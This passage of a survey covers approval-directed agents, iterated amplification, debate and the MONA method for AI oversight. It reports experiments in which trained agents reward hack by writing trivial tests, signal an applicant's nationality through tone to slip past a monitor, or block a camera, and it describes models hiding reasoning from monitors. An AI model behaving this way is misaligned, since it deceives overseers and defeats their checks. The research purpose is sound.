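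The result is encouraging but narrow. A search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels, so no agents had to learn to debate. The players also couldn't lie about a pixel, as a debater using words could. The researchers informally tried a similar game with human debaters, who could talk freely about a photo of a cat or dog but reveal only one pixel each. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but left formal tests for later.

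### Learning to give the overseer's answers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested bootstrapping on five small mathematical tasks. They called the method iterated amplification. An expert, H, answers a question with the help of several copies of the agent, X, and X learns to give the same answer by itself. Four processes run in parallel:

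1. H receives a question, puts a series of sub-questions to X, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate the way H chooses sub-questions and combines replies.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, which saves H the work.
4. X learns to predict those answers directly, without asking any sub-questions.

At first X answers at random, so it can only learn the answers that H finds without help. Once X can give these answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns to answer those. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a vast team of copies of H. The method is therefore a practical version of HCHᴾ, the form of HCH built on prediction.

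One task is to find where a given item ends up when 64 items are shuffled the same way up to 63 times. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle. To find the effect of 20, H asks X where the item is after 10, then where an item in that position would be after another 10. The other tasks include finding the distance between two points in a network and working out the value of a variable that depends on a chain of others.

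X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while H made only 6,000 to 24,000 decisions per task. Each question took about twice as much computation as it did for the comparison model. Errors accumulated because H needed several correct replies from X to answer a harder question. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of difficulty, but on these tasks the drop was small enough for learning to continue.

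The 2015 overseer and H both rely on copies of the agent they are training, and neither gets outside feedback on whether the final judgment is right. But H never scores anything. X imitates answers instead of searching for whatever wins approval, so training gives it less incentive to find ways to manipulate H. The amount of work is also easier to control, because H′ and X run between three and ten times per answer, whereas evaluations could multiply in the protocol. The drawback is that nobody checks X's replies along the way.

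The experiment used a short hand-written algorithm as H instead of a person, so it left out the hardest part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it provides no evidence on whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts, though they thought people probably could. In their example of comparing two designs for a transit system, copies of X would estimate the costs, look for risks and assess how well each design served different groups, and a human would decide how much each consideration mattered. The team of copies doesn't have to be efficient, because X can learn from ten copies that do even 10% better than one. This is weaker than the 2015 efficacy condition, which requires the overseer to judge as well as she would if she were as smart as her assistants.

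### What went into the 2018 sequence

In late 2018 Christiano collected his posts on the approach into a sequence, *Iterated Amplification*. It leaves out both *Concrete approval-directed agents* and ALBA, but includes the 2014 post on approval-directed agents and those on bootstrapping and HCH under the heading "Basic intuition". Christiano wrote that these intuitions, though much less formal than the scheme itself, might be more important. The scheme had become an outline into which a designer could put any suitable algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness. Several posts deal with weaknesses that ALBA had exposed, including one on "reliability amplification", or combining unreliable agents into a more reliable one.

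Approval still had a place in this outline. Later writers distinguish imitative amplification, in which the agent copies the amplified overseer's answers, from approval-based amplification, in which it tries to earn a high rating from her. The 2018 experiment used imitation, but the researchers suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training X to maximize it. Christiano later described maximizing the overseer's approval as his preferred way to do distillation, with a team of humans and AIs as the overseer.

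Christiano also had an answer to one of the main objections to the 2014 idea, that Arthur can't make a brilliant move unless Hugh would see the point of it. In iterated amplification the agent is supposed to be weaker than its overseer. It can defer to her judgment of an action's long-term results, so needing her approval doesn't limit what it can do.

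## What later experiments and critics show

### Rating steps without seeing the results

The 2015 protocol gives a learner no reason to act now for the sake of a later score. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prevents one kind of reward hacking, in which an early step sets up a high score for a later one. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the people who set the score did not intend. The paper cites Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea.

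MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total reward, rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T. MONA considers only the reward for step i, which is the sum of rᴵ, any immediate reward from the task, and rᴬ, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

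As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Good tests and trivially easy ones both score 0.1, but the program then scores 0.6 on good tests and 1 on easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent on the total, which is 0.7 with good tests and 1.1 with easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on that step's score alone, which is 0.1 either way, so the agent gains nothing from easy tests.

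Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem thoroughly. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. MONA agents scored lower than ordinarily trained agents on the tests they wrote, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

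In another setting, the agent had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent given ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, and described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

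The last setting was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where the agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. It is supposed to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from the original experiment's published data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent had a hacking rate of 0% and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA result is a best case, because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly.

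The ban on observing consequences proved essential. In a variant of the loan task, the overseer had a frozen model decide from the agent's summary, and based its approval on the result. The agent learned to slant its summaries to steer the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions.

MONA and the 2015 protocol both rate an action by how good it looks in advance, and both train each action only on its own score. But MONA has no challenger or recursive assistants, and it carries out the actions it scores, whereas the protocol does not. The MONA experiments scored every step automatically, so they don't show whether occasional checks by a person would be enough.

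### What MONA costs and what it misses

An overseer who rates actions in advance will reject some good plans because she doesn't see how they would help. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder until it proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, for the same reason that Arthur wouldn't play a chess move that Hugh couldn't appreciate.

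MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose rᴬ is the total reward an expert would expect to earn after the agent's action, and the agent picks the action with the highest rᴵ + rᴬ. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so the agent at least matches the expert, as a perfect imitator would, and does better wherever another option has a higher total.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. For example, an agent can write a program that recognizes the tests and returns memorized answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough that it can be evaluated and can't do unacceptable damage. They don't know how small that would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

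In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, has since reported in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that modern agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. This strengthens the case for a remedy, but MONA may not be the right one for much of this cheating. One example is hard-coding answers to tests, which an agent can do in a single step.

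Heath also replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers that had learned to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack the reward, so this pilot doesn't show whether learned approval would still be safe with a competent agent.

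Training with a critic might help with single-step hacks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a set-up close to the 2015 one with a challenger. One player proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge gives a verdict. Training this way led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI's feedback. Unlike B, the critic has to explain its objection, but an AI judge replaces the human overseer.

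### Can assistants make a person a better judge?

Christiano's efficacy condition requires a lot from the overseer's assistants. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested something less ambitious in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People recruited online checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web scored 87.7%.

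The AI scored 60.5% on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, compared with 71.3% for the human majority vote. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Like B in the 2015 plan, this is a low-effort way to choose what a person should review, but it relies on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. Only one kind, search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, but worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Showing people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts didn't help. With the evidence alone and majority voting on the difficult sentences,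 overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, people scored 82.7% without help, and seeing the evidence made no significant difference to their accuracy. Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. Practice may explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, since people from previous rounds could take part again.

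These results are a problem for a protocol that depends on explanations, because a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can make the overseer judge less accurately. Christiano did expect her to have other assistants who would look for faults. The study also took its correct answers from high-quality human raters, so it doesn't cover work that no unaided person could judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had more success with opposing arguments. Their five experiments tested 507 people on topics that most of the public knows little about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which the researchers assigned to either the true or the false side, produced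 no improvement. With weighted voting, the best group method, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The gain is substantial, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that people would get by guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. This inconsistency is a concern for schemes such as ALBA, in which AI systems oversee their successors.

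### Scoring what a model writes as it thinks

Christiano also hoped that overseers could approve an agent's thoughts. In current language models, the most accessible candidate for such thoughts is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can make bad behaviour harder to detect. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending out malicious code, which a scanner catches. If ordinary reinforcement learning then penalizes the agent whenever the scanner flags the code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Other researchers have found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to hide its undesired reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

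Suppose an overseer penalizes a model for writing that it will take a shortcut, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not writing about them. If the rest of the reward still favours shortcuts, training may well teach the model to keep taking them without mentioning them, and the overseer then loses her best evidence of what it is doing. Written reasoning is only one of the model's outputs, and the network can do some of its work without writing it down. A score for the text is therefore a poor substitute for Vᵢ, which was supposed to rank the model's internal decisions.

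Other ways of shaping internal processes remain open. For example, the fixed meanings in Christiano's 2016 scheme would prevent a program from simply relabeling a bad step, but nobody has shown how to train a large language model like that. The MONA loan experiment, in which the agent could base its decision only on the summary, provides more direct evidence. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone instead. The researchers suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training, and the reward for accurate decisions gave it a reason to find another way.

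MONA removed that incentive by not passing the reward for the decision back to the summary, and the resulting summaries were more neutral. This suggests that choosing which rewards reach a step can change what the model does at that step, without any penalty on its wording, though the evidence comes from a simple two-step task.

### Would a learned overseer endorse a disaster?

In a post, Christiano argued that "act-based" agents, his name for a family that includes approval-directed ones, should tolerate many errors. Even a system with only a vague understanding of people could guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. It could also guess that it should ask her what to do and not manipulate her, which would give her the chance to correct subtler mistakes.

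According to Christiano's summary on Arbital, Yudkowsky objected that a system might learn the wrong general rule from human behaviour. The rule might be that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but with values or a decision theory slightly different from their own. The system could then predict that people would approve of an action that kills them, because that action ranks highest under the rule it learned.

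Christiano was "not impressed". He thought a human would find the prediction comically bad, so the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that it was bad, or at least uncertain. He still thought it was pretty easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

Ryan Carey, another alignment researcher, replied that this works for the kinds of action humans usually take, but not necessarily for an agent that searches for the highest predicted approval. Suppose a predictor badly overrates one action in a million. An agent that samples actions at random will rarely pick that action, but one that compares all million and takes the highest-scoring one will always pick it. Christiano's reply doesn't address this problem, because a predictor can be right about nearly every fatal action and still get one wrong. The protocol's random checks would help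 only if they caught the error before the system did something irreversible.

### Putting the human inside the AI

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the alignment researcher Abram Demski gave a general account of why approval-direction might prevent manipulation. An agent that maximizes the output of a utility function may edit the function to produce higher numbers. If the agent instead uses its current function to judge a plan to edit it, the plan usually scores badly. A plan to brainwash a person likewise gets a low rating if she judges it now. Christiano made a similar point in his reply to Wei Dai.

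Demski argued that a real person can't inspect every plan an AI considers, so the AI needs a learned stand-in for her, and that the stand-in's judgments may differ from hers. Demski also argued that the stand-in may lack the knowledge to judge new ideas. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, estimates that useful work would require billions or trillions of evaluations. He also imagines an AI that wants to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up concept that would mean nothing to its supervisor or to a copy of her present judgment.

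Iterated amplification was Christiano's answer to both problems. Byrnes has never believed it would work well, and he expects AI systems built that way to be too weak to play an important part in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence. But he thinks approval-direction might be worth rescuing, with human pride as the model.

In Byrnes's example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it and immediately finds it unattractive, which protects Hugh from manipulation. Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", an innate drive that he hypothesizes in the human brain, and suggests that an AI with a brain-like design might have something similar.

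This is evidence that an intelligent agent can work this way, but not that it does so reliably. Byrnes accepts that Alex may deceive Hugh anyway if other motives are stronger. He also says he has no plan for building a safe AI on this basis.

One commenter doubted that humans show how to solve the problem of knowledge, since pride doesn't help if people who depend on others' approval are also limited by what those others can judge. Byrnes replied that his point was narrower. A physicist might take pride in acting in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, even though neither could evaluate string theory. The imagined figure affects the physicist's conduct, but somebody else has to assess the physics.

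The commenter then asked what would correct an imagined overseer whose approval diverged from what was good. Byrnes had no mechanism to offer. He compared his interest in pride to the Wright brothers' interest in soaring birds, which taught them something about flight but didn't look like their plane. The question is serious for his version, since the 2015 protocol at least sends some proposals to a real person.

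Another commenter worried that an AI might seek the approval of a collective of AIs rather than of humans, and that its values would drift with theirs. The commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands. The AI should be able to explain a new concept using simpler ones, and if it can't, the human can reject the plan. This is similar to Christiano's explicability condition, and it would also rule out a sound idea if the human couldn't understand the explanation.

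### Seeming good without being good

Christiano wrote in his post on act-based agents that such agents suggested a more optimistic picture of AI control. But he has also warned publicly about AI takeover. Farquhar and colleagues cite his post *What failure looks like* (2019) for the worry that agents may learn to subvert their evaluations and so seem good when they aren't. An approval-directed agent could fail in this way because it learns from a score and relies on its overseer to notice when a proposal only looks helpful.
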